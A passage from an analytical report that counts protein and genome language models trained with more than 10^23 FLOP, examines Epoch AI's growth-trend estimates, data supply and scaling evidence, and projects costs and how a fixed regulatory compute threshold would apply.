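| Evo 2 7B | February 2025 | Arc Institute and partners | 6.5 billion | 2.4 trillion | 9.4 × 10^22 | Simple count | Borderline |
| ProGen3 46B | April 2025 | Profluent | 46 billion, perhaps a quarter active | 1.5 trillion | About 1.0 × 10^23 | Count of active parameters | Borderline |
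| EDEN 28B | January 2026 | Basecamp Research | 28 billion | 9.7 trillion | 1.95 × 10^24 | Reported; count gives 1.63 × 10^24 | Clearly over |

On the strict count, four separately trained models clearly exceed 10^23 FLOP: the protein models xTrimoPGLM-100B and ESM3 98B, and the genome models Evo 2 40B and EDEN 28B. The genome models used the most compute. The model that used the least still used six times the threshold, so ordinary estimation error would not remove any of the four.

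Adding every model whose best single estimate exceeds 10^23 FLOP brings the total to six. There is little doubt that ESM C 6B belongs in this count. ProGen3 46B is included only because counting a quarter of its parameters as active gives 11.5 billion, slightly more than the 11.1 billion needed to exceed the threshold.

The broad count of 13 includes all ten models in the table and three that developers built from them. Two of the three are the structure predictors xT-Fold, which contains xTrimoPGLM-100B, and ESMFold2, which contains ESM C 6B. The third is the version of ESM3 98B that EvolutionaryScale trained further on examples of better and worse designs. Evo 2 7B is the only smaller version of a larger model in the table, and it is already counted as borderline.

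I would use the strict count for most purposes, because any laboratory could add to the broad one by training a small model on a large model's output. Brixi and colleagues, for example, trained a small classifier on Evo 2 40B's output to recognize harmful mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. If the compute used to train Evo 2 40B is included, the classifier took more than 2 × 10^24 FLOP, although its own training presumably took little compute.

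Reuse of this kind is common. In its 2026 survey, Epoch AI found that 253 of the 1,196 models were fine-tuned from existing ones, including 58 from ESM2 models of various sizes. If a stricter convention put ESM2-15B above 10^23 FLOP, every model built on it would also be above the threshold, and the broad count could rise sharply without any new large training run.

### How complete the count is

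The count of four is a minimum, because Epoch AI's databases, the best public lists of biological models, omit some models and lack compute estimates for others. As of June 2025, Epoch AI had compute estimates for 147 of the 368 models in its biology database (40 percent) and parameter counts for 157. According to Epoch AI's documentation, some important models are probably missing.

By then, three of the models above had clearly exceeded 10^23 FLOP. The 221 models without estimates almost certainly include fewer than another four or five above that threshold, the number expected if they resembled the 147 with estimates. Villalobos and Atanasov gave priority to recent models at the frontier of capability, scale or impact when they expanded the database, and developers like to advertise large training runs. The models without estimates are more likely to be small academic projects or to have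 designs that make their training compute hard to calculate.

Epoch AI's larger survey has a different weakness, because it relied mostly on software to read the papers. A language model screened about 34,000 candidate papers, and another extracted the details of each biological model. Researchers gave only 72 of the 1,196 models dedicated manual annotation. Epoch AI told the software to record training compute only if the paper stated it. If a paper gave 40 billion parameters and 9 trillion tokens, which are enough to estimate compute, but didn't state the compute itself, the field would stay empty unless a person filled it in later.

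That gap is fairly easy to narrow, because the survey's database also lists parameters and tokens. If a network uses all its parameters for each token, its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP when parameters multiplied by tokens exceed 1.7 × 10^22. Someone could sort the database by that product and check the top entries by hand for mixture-of-experts models and for token figures that give the size of the dataset instead of the number of tokens processed in training.

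The database is missing some models. Epoch AI's software couldn't retrieve 643 of the papers. Researchers downloaded 478 of those by hand and left out the other 165, which they would have had to buy individually. The search also started from academic papers, so it could miss a model that a company described only in a press release.

The table leaves out Genos, GenBio's AIDO models and Microsoft's NatureLM because this report has no estimate for them based on their developers' own figures. They could be above or below 10^23 FLOP. The number of parameters used for each token and the number of training tokens are enough for a quick check. A model that uses 10 billion parameters for each token passes 10^23 FLOP after 1.7 trillion tokens, and one that uses 4 billion passes it after 4.2 trillion.

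Structure predictors released in 2025 and 2026 are harder to check, because estimating their training compute usually requires the number of chips and the training time. Epoch AI's rough one-tenth ratio put AlphaFold 3 near 10^23 FLOP, and by the same ratio a large new structure predictor could easily be near it too.

Companies' unpublished models are the biggest unknown. Universities developed most of the models in the 2026 survey, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it has limited insight into what biotech and pharmaceutical companies build in-house. A training run of 10^23 FLOP takes about 11 days on 256 H100 chips at 40 percent utilization, and Epoch AI's cost estimate for the largest runs implies that it would cost less than a million dollars. A drug company could afford that for a single project, and it would have little reason to publish the parameter and token counts that outsiders need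 to estimate the compute.

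## How fast training compute has grown, and why growth slowed

Epoch AI has made two very different estimates of how fast training compute in biology has grown. In early 2024, it estimated that compute grew 8 to 10 times a year. In 2025, it estimated 3.7 times a year for protein and DNA language models and 2.2 times for specialized models such as AlphaFold, after a slowdown that began around 2021. Over three years, compute grows about 730-fold at 9 times a year and about 50-fold at 3.7 times a year.

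### Two ways of fitting the trend

The 2024 estimate is a single exponential trend over about six years. The dataset mixed large training runs with very small ones, and one line fitted it poorly, so Epoch AI removed the smallest 20, 30 or 40 percent of models in each 365-day period and fitted a line to the rest. The three cutoffs gave growth of 8.7 to 10.4 times a year. That range reflects only the choice of cutoff, and Epoch AI acknowledges there is no principled way to choose one.

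For its 2025 estimate, Epoch AI started with data on 361 biological models, 163 of them with compute figures. It separated language models from specialized models and kept only those that ranked among the four largest of their kind at release, which left 18 language models and 17 specialized ones. It then fitted each group on a logarithmic scale, both with one straight line and with two joined lines of different slopes, trying every month as the possible break.

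The best-fitting break in the training compute trend for language models was in May 2021, after which compute grew 3.7 times a year. For specialized models, the break was in May 2022, and compute grew 2.2 times a year afterwards. Villalobos and Atanasov describe a similar pattern in training dataset size, which rose steeply from 2017 to 2021 and more slowly after that.

The two estimates are compatible if the early growth was very fast. If compute grew 20-fold a year from January 2018 to May 2021, and 3.7-fold a year from then to January 2024, the average would have been about 9.5-fold a year. Such fast growth is easier from a small base, because a team that trains on one chip can move to a hundred within a year or two, but few teams can then move to ten thousand.

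### How firm the slowdown is

The result depends on how many models count as the frontier. Epoch AI repeated the analysis using only the largest model at each date, and again using the ten largest. The ranges in the table come from refitting the trend 1,000 times on random resamples of the same models.

| Models kept at each date | Language models: break | Growth per year since | Specialized models: break | Growth per year since |
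|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | May 2021 | 4.0 (2.0 to 7.5) | December 2020 | 2.3 (1.3 to 4.4) |
| Four largest | May 2021 | 3.7 (2.0 to 6.0) | May 2022 | 2.2 (1.1 to 7.4) |
| Ten largest | September 2021 | 2.7 (0.7 to 8.3) | December 2022 | 4.3 (0.3 to 22) |

In the row for the ten largest models, training compute appears to have grown faster for specialized models than for language models, the reverse of the other two rows. However, the ranges in that row are wide enough to include a decline in compute. Epoch AI prefers to use the four largest models because the top ten includes models far from the frontier, while keeping only the largest leaves 11 models in each category.

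The evidence for two lines over one is also weak. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared them with the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalizes a fit for each extra parameter. For language models, two lines with a break between them scored better by 2.09, which by the usual rule of thumb means odds of a little under 3 to 1 in favor of a break. The 90 percent interval runs from 37.04 in favor of a break to 4.18 against it, so a single line did better in some of the resamples. The evidence is stronger for specialized models, with a difference of 6.67, but that interval also includes values that favor a single line.

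Epoch AI's coverage of models from before 2020 is thin. If it missed a large model from 2018 or 2019, the early growth would look too steep and the later slowdown too sharp. Epoch AI considers this unlikely because large training runs tend to attract attention. The break for language models stays at May 2021 whether each fitted line has to cover at least three, five or eight models. Slower growth since about 2021 is the better reading of the data, but 18 models are too few to establish it firmly.

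### The trend against later models

ESM3's largest version, from June 2024, is a convenient starting point for a test. At 3.7 times a year, the largest model should have reached about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP by February 2025. Evo 2 40B came out that month with 2.25 × 10^24, which is close. Epoch AI may have included Evo 2 in its fit, however, so the following months are a better test. By October 2026, about 2.28 years after ESM3, the trend gives

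1.07 × 10^24 × 3.7^2.28 = 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is nine times the compute of Evo 2 40B, which is still the largest publicly known run. Even growth of 2.0 times a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, would give 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP. EDEN, the largest model since Evo 2, used slightly less compute than Evo 2.

The record depends on what one or two laboratories decide to do, so the four largest models as a group are also a useful measure of growth. In January 2024 these were xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM2-15B, ProtT5-XXL and ESM2-3B, with a geometric mean of about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Two years later they were Evo 2 40B, EDEN 28B, ESM3 98B and xTrimoPGLM-100B, with a geometric mean of 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The mean therefore grew by a factor of 4.2 a year, slightly above the trend. No model is known to have entered the group since, so the average from January 2024 to October 2026 is lower, at a factor of 2.8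 a year.

The compute used for the largest training run has stopped growing for now, while the next-largest runs have caught up. An unpublished model, or a published one without a compute estimate, could change this conclusion. Too few of the structure predictors from 2025 and 2026 have usable compute figures to test the trend for specialized models in the same way.

### The supply of distinct sequences

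One explanation for slower growth is that developers are running short of new proteins to train on. Sequence databases grow much more slowly than training compute has. Epoch AI compared their sizes between 2022 and 2023:

| Data | Example | Entries | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequences | GenBank and its partner databases | 3.4 billion | 31% (GenBank) |
| Metagenomic proteins | MGnify | 3 billion | 20% |
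| Annotated proteins | UniProtKB | 252 million | 6.7% |
| Experimental structures | Protein Data Bank | 213,000 | 6.5% |

If the number of distinct proteins grows by 20 percent a year and training compute grows by a factor of 3.7, the remaining factor of 3.1 has to come from larger networks or more passes through the same data. With DNA, the remaining factor is still 2.8.

Many of the new entries also add little, because they are increasingly similar to old ones. UniRef comes in versions that merge similar sequences to different degrees. Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025) found in *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* that the version that keeps nearly every sequence has grown fastest since 2011, while the version that merges sequences at least 50 percent identical has grown most slowly.

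Metagenomic data is far more plentiful than UniRef data. When EvolutionaryScale clustered the proteins for ESM C at 70 percent identity, it got 83 million clusters from UniRef, only about 3 percent of the total. The metagenomic sources supplied the rest, with 372 million from MGnify and 2 billion from the Joint Genome Institute, a US sequencing center. But metagenomic proteins made up just 64 percent of the training data for the first million steps and 37.5 percent for the last 500,000, so the developers evidently valued UniRef more.

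If the rest came from UniRef, ESM C trained on about 2.8 trillion UniRef tokens. One protein of 300 amino acids from each cluster would provide only 25 billion tokens, so ESM C would have trained on them more than 100 times. Drawing different members of each cluster would reduce exact repetition, but those proteins would still be close relatives. Metagenomic proteins have weaknesses too, as Epoch AI notes. Most are missing one end of the chain, because sequencing often captures only part of a gene, and they rarely come with detailed information about function.

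A shortage of data can't easily explain a slowdown in 2021. Epoch AI estimated in early 2024 that public databases held over 7 billion distinct proteins, nearly ten times as many as the largest runs had used. ESM2-15B, released a year after the supposed slowdown, was trained repeatedly on a small, curated part of the available data.

The explanation fits later years better. ProGen3's training set has 3.4 billion full-length proteins, almost half of Epoch AI's total. The two largest runs since the start of 2025 both used DNA, which is more plentiful. But switching to DNA was a one-time gain, and DNA databases aren't growing fast enough to supply several times as many letters each year.

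Repeating training data may also harm a model less than it seems to. Cheng and colleagues used the same amount of compute to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model for about five passes over the data and a 10.7-billion-parameter model for about 1.4. The models' perplexities on unfamiliar proteins were 10.33 and 10.21, a very small difference. A developer with plenty of compute could therefore use it on a few extra passes, but probably not on dozens.

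### What the scaling experiments found

Growth may also have slowed because larger runs haven't improved the models enough to be worth the cost. Early results provided little evidence of this. *RITA* (2022), a study of models that generate proteins, found that larger models had lower perplexity on all four of its test datasets.

In 2024, two groups tried to measure the returns from more compute systematically, and their results disagree. Cheng and colleagues fitted scaling laws for models that fill in hidden letters and for models that predict the next letter. For each tenfold increase in compute, next-letter models need about 4 times as many parameters and 3 times as many tokens, a more even split than for hidden-letter models. Prediction error kept falling for both kinds of model, but slowly. According to the fitted curves, ten times the compute lowers it by about 7.5 percent for hidden-letter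 models and 6 percent for next-letter models.

They also tested the law by training new models with the compute budgets of existing ones. One, with 10.7 billion parameters, had the same budget as ESM2-3B but was trained on about a quarter as many tokens. It did better on 7 of 8 tasks, though the gains were modest. It identified the right fold for 72 percent of proteins, compared with 69 percent for ESM2-3B, and was no better at predicting contacts between amino acids.

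Serrano, Ciudad and Molina (2024), in *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?*, found no such steady improvement. They trained models with 5 to 650 million parameters, each for a single pass through 6.5 to 20.8 billion tokens. All of them ended up at about the same training error, a loss of 2.45, whatever their size. A model with 35 million parameters, trained for one hour on a single H100, reached a perplexity of 11.43 on proteins it hadn't seen. Serrano and colleagues set this beside published figures of 10.98 for ESM2-15B and 10.81 for xTrimoPGLM-100B. By the simple count their model took at most

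6 × 35,000,000 × 6,500,000,000 = 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP,

or less than a fifty-thousandth of ESM2-15B's compute.

The numbers aren't comparable because they come from different test proteins. The plateau also doesn't hold for every model. A loss of 2.45 corresponds to a perplexity of about 11.6, while xTrimoPGLM-100B reached a perplexity of 6.70, or a loss of about 1.9, on proteins closer to its training data. Small models trained on a single pass through the data may stop improving early.

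The same paper's recommendations for model size are not credible. For a budget of 10^17 FLOP, the fitted curve gives an optimal size of 50.6 billion parameters, but a network that large would use up the budget after about 330,000 tokens, or roughly a thousand proteins. In the other fit, tokens grow much faster than parameters, which is almost the opposite of Cheng and colleagues' result. Cheng and colleagues' law is the better guide because it covers more compute and predicted the results of new training runs.

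Their law calls for about 670 billion distinct tokens at 10^24 FLOP for a model that fills in hidden letters, and 1.6 trillion for one that predicts the next letter. Cheng and colleagues estimate that the main protein databases together hold at least 600 billion tokens after merging close duplicates. These are rough extrapolations, but they suggest that protein models of ESM3's size are already close to running short of distinct data.

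### Mutation effects, where larger models do worse

The clearest evidence against scaling comes from tests of how well models predict the effects of mutations. ProteinGym is a standard collection of experiments in which biologists made many mutations in a protein and measured how well each version worked. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, compared the six ESM2 models on 154 of these experiments. The model with 650 million parameters did better than the larger ones, with 3 billion and 15 billion, and better than the smaller ones. *Efficient inference, training, and fine-tuning of protein language models* found that the same model did best in a separate test on 94 human proteins.

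Hou and colleagues also explained why. The usual method of scoring a mutation compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the mutated and original amino acids. Larger models predict the original more accurately, and for some proteins ESM2-15B gives it a probability close to 1 at almost every position. Every mutation then looks harmful, and the scores no longer separate serious mutations from mild ones. The smallest models spread probability across many amino acids at every position, so nearly all mutations look harmless.

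For the human protein PTEN, predictions from the 150-million-parameter version of ESM2 had a correlation of 0.55 with the measured effects of mutations on cell growth. The correlations for the 8-million and 15-billion-parameter versions were both below 0.3. Predictions were best when the model gave the original amino acid a probability of around 0.3, and in that range ESM2 models of all sizes performed about equally well.

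Other models have the same problem as ESM2. *protein lms* (2026), a blog post that summarizes an essay by ProteinGym's lead developer, Pascal Notin, reports that performance in several families of models plateaus after 1 billion parameters and declines after 5 billion. The best methods combine related sequences with three-dimensional structures, and even simple methods of this kind outperform language models with billions of parameters. Evo and Evo 2 rank near the bottom, despite the extra information in DNA.

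More data doesn't reliably help on this test either. Spinner and colleagues tested 14 small AMPLIFY models with the same design, each trained on a different yearly version of UniRef from 2011 to 2024. Average performance went up and down, and fell between 2018 and 2021 even though the database gained about a billion sequences. But for one bacterial enzyme, beta-lactamase, the correlation rose from about 0.25 to more than 0.6 over the years.

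Spinner and colleagues conclude that the models have not yet run out of useful data. That is a generous reading, because the curve is uneven and each model was trained only once, so some of the ups and downs may be chance. The preprint *Protein Language Models: Is Scaling Necessary?* raises a more basic doubt about the data. It argues that scaling helps only if the databases accurately represent which proteins work, and nobody collected them for that purpose.

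### Claims that scale still pays

The companies that trained the largest protein models report larger gains from scale, mostly on other tasks. Profluent generated proteins with ProGen3 models of several sizes and counted the distinct ones, using a threshold of 30 percent sequence identity. The 46-billion-parameter model produced 59 percent more distinct proteins than the 3-billion-parameter model and 198 percent more than the 339-million-parameter model. In the laboratory, cells generally made proteins from models of every size about as well as natural ones, with no clear gain from scale in how often the proteins could be made.

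Profluent also trained ProGen3 further on laboratory measurements, a step it calls alignment. The largest model's correlation with measured protein fitness rose from 0.33 to 0.67, and larger models gained more than smaller ones. These gains are the best answer to the ProteinGym results, because they suggest that large models have learned useful information that the usual scoring method doesn't detect.

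But laboratory data can also improve small models a great deal without making them larger. Spinner and colleagues combined an AMPLIFY model of 120 million parameters with a simple regression on measured mutations. The average correlation rose from 0.38 to 0.52 when the regression used a tenth of the measurements, and to about 0.675 when it used 80 percent. These results are only loosely comparable with ProGen3's, because the tests differ and AMPLIFY's training and test mutations could fall at the same position in a protein, which makes prediction easier.

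Microsoft's work on *The Dayhoff Atlas*, a collection of protein sequences and models that generate proteins, compares the effects of scale and data more directly. Cells could produce about 28 percent of the proteins generated by a 170-million-parameter model trained on ordinary UniRef data, and 35.7 percent of those from a 3-billion-parameter model trained on more data. The best result, 51.7 percent, came from a 170-million-parameter model whose training data included artificial sequences designed to fit protein structures.

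EvolutionaryScale claims "non-diminishing returns" for ESM C up to 6 billion parameters. It used small models to predict how well larger ones would identify contacts between amino acids, and the larger ones matched the prediction. But the returns are non-diminishing only in the sense that multiplying compute by the same factor brings the same gain each time. If one gain takes ten times the compute, the next gain of the same size takes a hundred times the original amount.

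ESM3's contact scores rose by about 0.04 for each tenfold increase in compute between the smallest and middle versions, but by only about 0.02 between the middle and largest. Some of this slowdown is unavoidable as a score approaches its maximum of 1, and ESM3's design scores rose much more.

### Smaller models that match larger ones

If better methods let a small model do the work of a large one, developers have less reason to increase training compute. EvolutionaryScale describes its 300-million-parameter ESM C as similar to ESM2-650M, and its 600-million-parameter version as a rival to ESM2-3B that approaches ESM2-15B. The savings look different in training compute:

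| ESM C version | Compared with | Parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300M | ESM2-650M | About half | 3.2 times as much |
| 600M | ESM2-3B | About a fifth | 1.3 times as much |
| 600M | ESM2-15B | About a 26th | 0.28 times as much |

In the first two comparisons, the smaller model took more compute to train. EvolutionaryScale trained both small versions past the point that would give the best result for the compute, so that they would take less compute to run. This makes sense for a model that thousands of biologists will use. The smaller model took much less compute to train only in the comparison with ESM2-15B, and there it comes close to the larger model's performance but doesn't match it.

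Other work does suggest that training can take less compute. Valence Labs' *Tackling protein language model training* describes a model from the biotech company Genentech that took 24 GPU-hours to train and predicted mutation effects nearly as well as a 3-billion-parameter ESM model, which had taken more than 15,000 times as many GPU-hours. But the small model was worse at predicting amino acids, with a perplexity of 13.72 according to Serrano and colleagues. Large models also have the least advantage on mutation effects, so the close result reflects the choice of test as much as the training method.

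Efficiency can also encourage larger runs. ProGen3's mixture-of-experts design made it practical to train a 46-billion-parameter model, using about a quarter of the compute it would otherwise have needed. Better methods probably explain why many laboratories are content with small models, but they explain much less about why nobody has announced a run larger than Evo 2's.

### Data, compute and money

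Epoch AI judged in 2026 that data limits biological AI more than compute does, but this judgement did not come from a test. Evidence on mutation effects and protein expression supports it, since laboratory measurements and better-chosen sequences improved results more than larger networks did. Evidence from protein design is more favorable to scale.

Money must matter too. The 2025 trend gives 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for October 2026. Training with that much compute would cost on the order of $100 million at the price per operation implied by Epoch AI's cost estimate for the largest runs. General AI companies can afford that, but a university or a protein-design startup would need strong evidence that the model would be much better before spending that much.

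Those who favor scaling reply that hand-built biological knowledge helps at first but holds models back later. Latent Space calls this the "bitter lesson" for proteins, after an argument in AI that general methods with more compute eventually do better. For example, AlphaFold 2's comparison of related proteins works poorly for antibodies because antibodies mutate too quickly to have useful relatives. ESMFold2 builds on a plain language model instead, and Latent Space reports that it beats AlphaFold 3 on some of the hardest problems. But its training data includes structures predicted by AlphaFold 2, so it still depends indirectly on comparing related proteins.

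Supporters also dispute that the data is running out. Profluent says in a press release that its growing database holds about 80 billion proteins, more than twenty times the number used for ProGen3, though it's unclear how many are distinct enough to be useful. Spinner and colleagues cite estimates of up to a trillion microbial species on Earth, most of which nobody has sequenced. On this view, money can solve a data shortage. Biohub is acting on that view and has joined US government agencies and other funders in committing nearly $2 billion to collecting biological data for AI.

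Biohub has been slower to train larger language models. The language model it released in May 2026 was ESM C, which dates from 2024 and took less than a quarter of the compute the same team had already used for ESM3.

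## What a fixed 10^23 line would cover in the coming years

If training compute grows at a steady rate, laboratories should replace models just under the 10^23 FLOP line with models over it by a predictable date. Enough time has passed since early 2024 to check such predictions.

### A test on the past

In its first count, Epoch AI found more than a dozen models within a factor of ten of the line, so at least 13 had reached 10^22 FLOP. If the whole field grows by a factor g each year, the time a given place in the ranking takes to go from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP is

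years = log 10 ÷ log g.

At the end of that time, at least 13 models should be above the 10^23 FLOP line. This forecast follows from the 2024 count and any of the growth rates in the previous section, but Epoch AI didn't publish it. The table counts from January 2024 and compares the forecast with the models known to have been released by each date.

| Growth per year | Years from 10^22 to 10^23 | Date | Forecast over the line | Clearly over | Best estimate over |
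|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.7 times | 1.1 | February 2025 | 13 or more | 3 | 4 |
| 3.7 times | 1.8 | October 2025 | 13 or more | 3 | 5 |
| 2.7 times | 2.3 | May 2026 | 13 or more | 4 | 6 |

All three forecasts were too high. In October 2026, still only six models have a best estimate above 10^23 FLOP, and even the forecast with the slowest growth gave at least twice that many. Because the model ranked thirteenth by compute is still below the line, compute at that rank must have grown by less than a factor of 2.3 a year.

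The public lists could have missed some models. Seven more would be enough to make the forecast at 2.7 times a year correct, and the smaller EDEN models and the Chinese and American models without estimates might supply a few of them. The starting figure is also uncertain. Only eight separately trained models with 10^22 FLOP or more from that period have estimates above, counting xTrimoPGLM-100B, so a fairer forecast might have been eight, which is still too many.

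The most likely reason for the miss is that training compute grew faster for the largest runs than for the rest. For the four largest models as a group, it grew 2.8-fold a year. For the sixth-largest model, it grew 2.1-fold a year, from 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP in January 2024 (ProGen2-xlarge) to about 1.04 × 10^23 FLOP in October 2026 (ProGen3).

Most models are far below the line. *GENEB* (2026), a comparison of 40 genome models, lists none with more than 7 billion parameters and only ten with a billion or more. A model with 500 million parameters would have to be trained on 33 trillion tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP, more than three times as many as were used for the largest EDEN model.

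### Projections from today's models

The same reasoning works forward. If compute at every place in the ranking grows by a factor g each year, then

models over the line after t years = today's models above 10^23 ÷ g^t.

For example, 3.7-fold growth for one year lowers the cut to 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP. Any model above that today stands for a successor that would be over the line next year. The formula therefore needs a list of the models just below the line as well as those above it. Thirteen separately trained models have estimates between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP, including the smaller ESM C models, whose totals appear again in Biohub's *ESMC 600M*:

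| Range (FLOP) | Models, with estimates in units of 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 5 to 10 × 10^22 | AlphaFold 3 (very rough), Evo 2 7B (9.4), ESM2-15B (7.8) |
| 2 to 5 × 10^22 | ProtT5-XXL (3.7), ESM3 7B (2.5), ESM C 600M (2.2) |
| 1 to 2 × 10^22 | ESM2-3B (1.8), ProtT5-XL (1.7), ProGen2-xlarge (1.4), ESM C 300M (1.3), Evo 1 (1.3), Nucleotide Transformer (1.2), ProtBERT (about 1) |

The next table applies the formula to these 13 models and the six above the line. The first row uses the growth rate at sixth place since 2024, which is close to the bottom of Epoch AI's range for language models. The other rows use the three rates from the test. The last two columns show when the largest run, starting from Evo 2 40B's 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP, would reach the executive order's general threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

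| Growth per year | Over the line, October 2027 | Over the line, October 2028 | 10^26, growing since February 2025 | 10^26, growing from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times (pace since 2024) | 9 | 11 | Early 2030 | Late 2031 |
| 2.7 times (slow) | About 10 | About 15 | Late 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 3.7 times (middle) | 10 | 20 or more | Early 2028 | September 2029 |
| 8.7 times (fast) | 18 | Far more than 20 | November 2026 | Mid-2028 |

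The projections for 2027 are similar except under fast growth, because few models used between 2.5 and 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. In 2028 the cutoff reaches the range between 1 and 2 × 10^22, which contains many models, so small differences in the growth rate start to affect the count. The list is too incomplete to use below 10^22, so the highest projections are only minimums.

The first row deserves the most weight because the faster rates have already proved wrong once. A cruder method gives nearly the same answer. The number of models whose best estimate is over the line rose from one to six in 2.75 years, a little under two a year. At that pace, it would reach eight in October 2027 and about ten a year later.

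The formula has other weaknesses. It assumes one growth rate for the whole field, which was wrong for 2024 to 2026. It also treats each model as a separate decision, although developers usually train several sizes together. Evo 2 7B, for example, took about a 24th of the compute of Evo 2 40B. If the next flagship took 10^25 FLOP and had a smaller version in the same proportion, that version would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, and one project would add two models to the count. And seven of the 13 models below the line date from 2023 or earlier, so either few developers now train at that scale or the lists don't record the ones who do.

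If the training compute of the largest protein or genome model starts growing 3.7 times a year again now, it will reach 10^26 FLOP around September 2029. That is a 44-fold increase over Evo 2, which takes 2.9 years at this rate. The usual calculation counts those years from Evo 2's date of February 2025 and gives early 2028. But no model is known to have passed Evo 2 in the 20 months since, so reaching 10^26 by early 2028 would now require growth of about 21 times a year.

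A run of that size would also need a great deal of data. Scaling Evo 2's parameters and tokens equally gives a network of about 270 billion parameters that reads 62 trillion DNA letters:

6 × 2.7 × 10^11 × 6.2 × 10^13 = 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

That would be seven passes through Evo 2's training set. With today's data, a run of 10^26 FLOP before 2030 looks unlikely.

### What a 10^23 run costs

At 40 percent utilization, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so 10^23 operations take

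10^23 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^8 seconds,

or about 70,000 chip-hours. Rental prices depend on who is measuring them. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives that figure for an index of actual transactions at specialist AI cloud companies in mid-October, and a median of $3.53 for advertised offers from 34 providers.

| Utilization | H100-hours for 10^23 FLOP | At $2.74 an hour | At $3.53 an hour |
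|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94,000 | $256,000 | $330,000 |
| 40% | 70,000 | $192,000 | $248,000 |
| 50% | 56,000 | $154,000 | $198,000 |

These figures agree with the estimate in *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) that 10^23 FLOP costs "hundreds of thousands of dollars or more". That estimate is based on cloud prices from December 2023 and the same range of utilization.

Epoch AI's more recent figure of "high millions of dollars" for a run of 10^24 FLOP is harder to reconcile with these costs. Ten times the cost of a 10^23 run at 40 percent utilization is $1.9 to $2.5 million. To reach $8 million, an H100 would have to rent for more than $11 an hour. Older hardware could explain the difference, because the same work takes about 2.2 million chip-hours on A100s. At that number of hours, $8 million is about $3.60 an hour, a plausible list price at a large cloud company.

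Rounding is another possible explanation. The largest runs in that survey's range took more than 10^24 FLOP, and Evo 2 40B would cost $4.3 million at the lower price and 40 percent utilization, or $7.4 million at the higher price and 30 percent. Epoch AI doesn't show its calculation, so it's unclear whether rounding is the cause. The lower figure is the better guide for anyone renting H100s today. Using it also lowers the estimated cost of the run that the 2025 trend implies for October 2026, from the order of $100 million to about $40 to $50 million.

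A fixed amount of compute became more expensive in 2026, though it normally gets cheaper as chips age and better ones replace them. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported in the spring that H100 rental prices had risen 40 percent as demand from general AI companies rose sharply. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz showing a 35 percent rise since January. If the transaction index rose by as much, a 10^23 run cost about $142,000 at the start of the year. Rents for Nvidia's newer H200 and B200 chips more than doubled.

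These figures each cover one successful run. They leave out staff, storage, failed attempts and the smaller experiments a team needs before it commits to a large network, so a project's budget could easily be twice as high.

Many organizations can now afford a training run of 10^23 FLOP. The cost is trivial for a large drug company and small for a well-funded startup. The first $142 million that EvolutionaryScale raised would have paid for more than 500 such runs. A non-profit institute with a computing budget or a sponsor can also afford one, and Arc Institute has already trained a model with more than 20 times as much compute.

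Only some university groups could train a model with 10^23 FLOP. Renting the chips would cost a quarter of a million dollars, much of an ordinary research grant, but a university that owns 64 H100s could do the run on them in 46 days. It isn't practical for a group with only a few chips, since four H100s would need two years. *dnaHNet* (2026), a new genome model, trained each of its three sizes on four A100- or H100-class chips.

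At current compute rental prices, startups and research institutes can afford a training run of 10^24 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $190 to $250 million, which only large companies, governments and a few very rich foundations could pay.

### The case for raising the line

By the end of March 2024, Rahman and colleagues had found 81 AI models of all kinds trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, including 21 published in 2022 and 42 in 2023. Another 86 may have exceeded that level, but their training details were unconfirmed. At other compute levels too, once the first model had been trained, others followed at an increasing rate. Rahman and colleagues concluded that thresholds may need to rise over time to stay focused on the most advanced models.

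On this view, biology is following the same path as language models, a few years behind. Five developers have already trained a model whose best compute estimate is above 10^23 FLOP, and anyone with a serious budget can now afford to do the same. Few have done so as of 2026, but by 2030 it would be an ordinary research project, much as training a model of GPT-3's size became unremarkable.

The burden would also fall more on universities, which build the vast majority of publicly documented biological models, according to Epoch AI. The companies that dominate general AI can hire someone to write reports about security and testing, but a ten-person laboratory would have to take time from its research to write them. Heim and Koessler treat this as one reason to raise a threshold, because as compute gets cheaper, more developers with few resources fall within its scope, and both reporting and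 government oversight become more costly.

The European Commission's guidelines also still use 10^23 FLOP, classifying a model as general-purpose if it took more than that to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) argues that this wording seems to leave out protein and genome models, and that the Commission's AI Office should include them. The office could decide that protein sequences are a kind of language, or use a clause for models that fall outside the main criterion but show "significant generality". If it did the first, the table of models above 10^23 FLOP would become a rough list of candidates for regulation.

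Hopkins anticipates the concern about academics by pointing out that the EU law exempts models developed solely for research. The law's strictest duties apply only to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10^25 FLOP. No known biological model has reached that level.

Universities have trained few models with more than 10^23 FLOP, which weakens the case for raising the line. Of the 81 such models that Rahman and colleagues found, academic institutions built two on their own and six with companies, although 10^23 FLOP cost them no more than it costs a biologist. Biology departments might be even slower to train models this large, because they have good small models to build on and a third of a million dollars pays for many laboratory experiments.

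Raising the line on a schedule could also overshoot. If it had risen 3.7-fold a year since October 2023, it would now stand at

10^23 × 3.7^3 = 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP,

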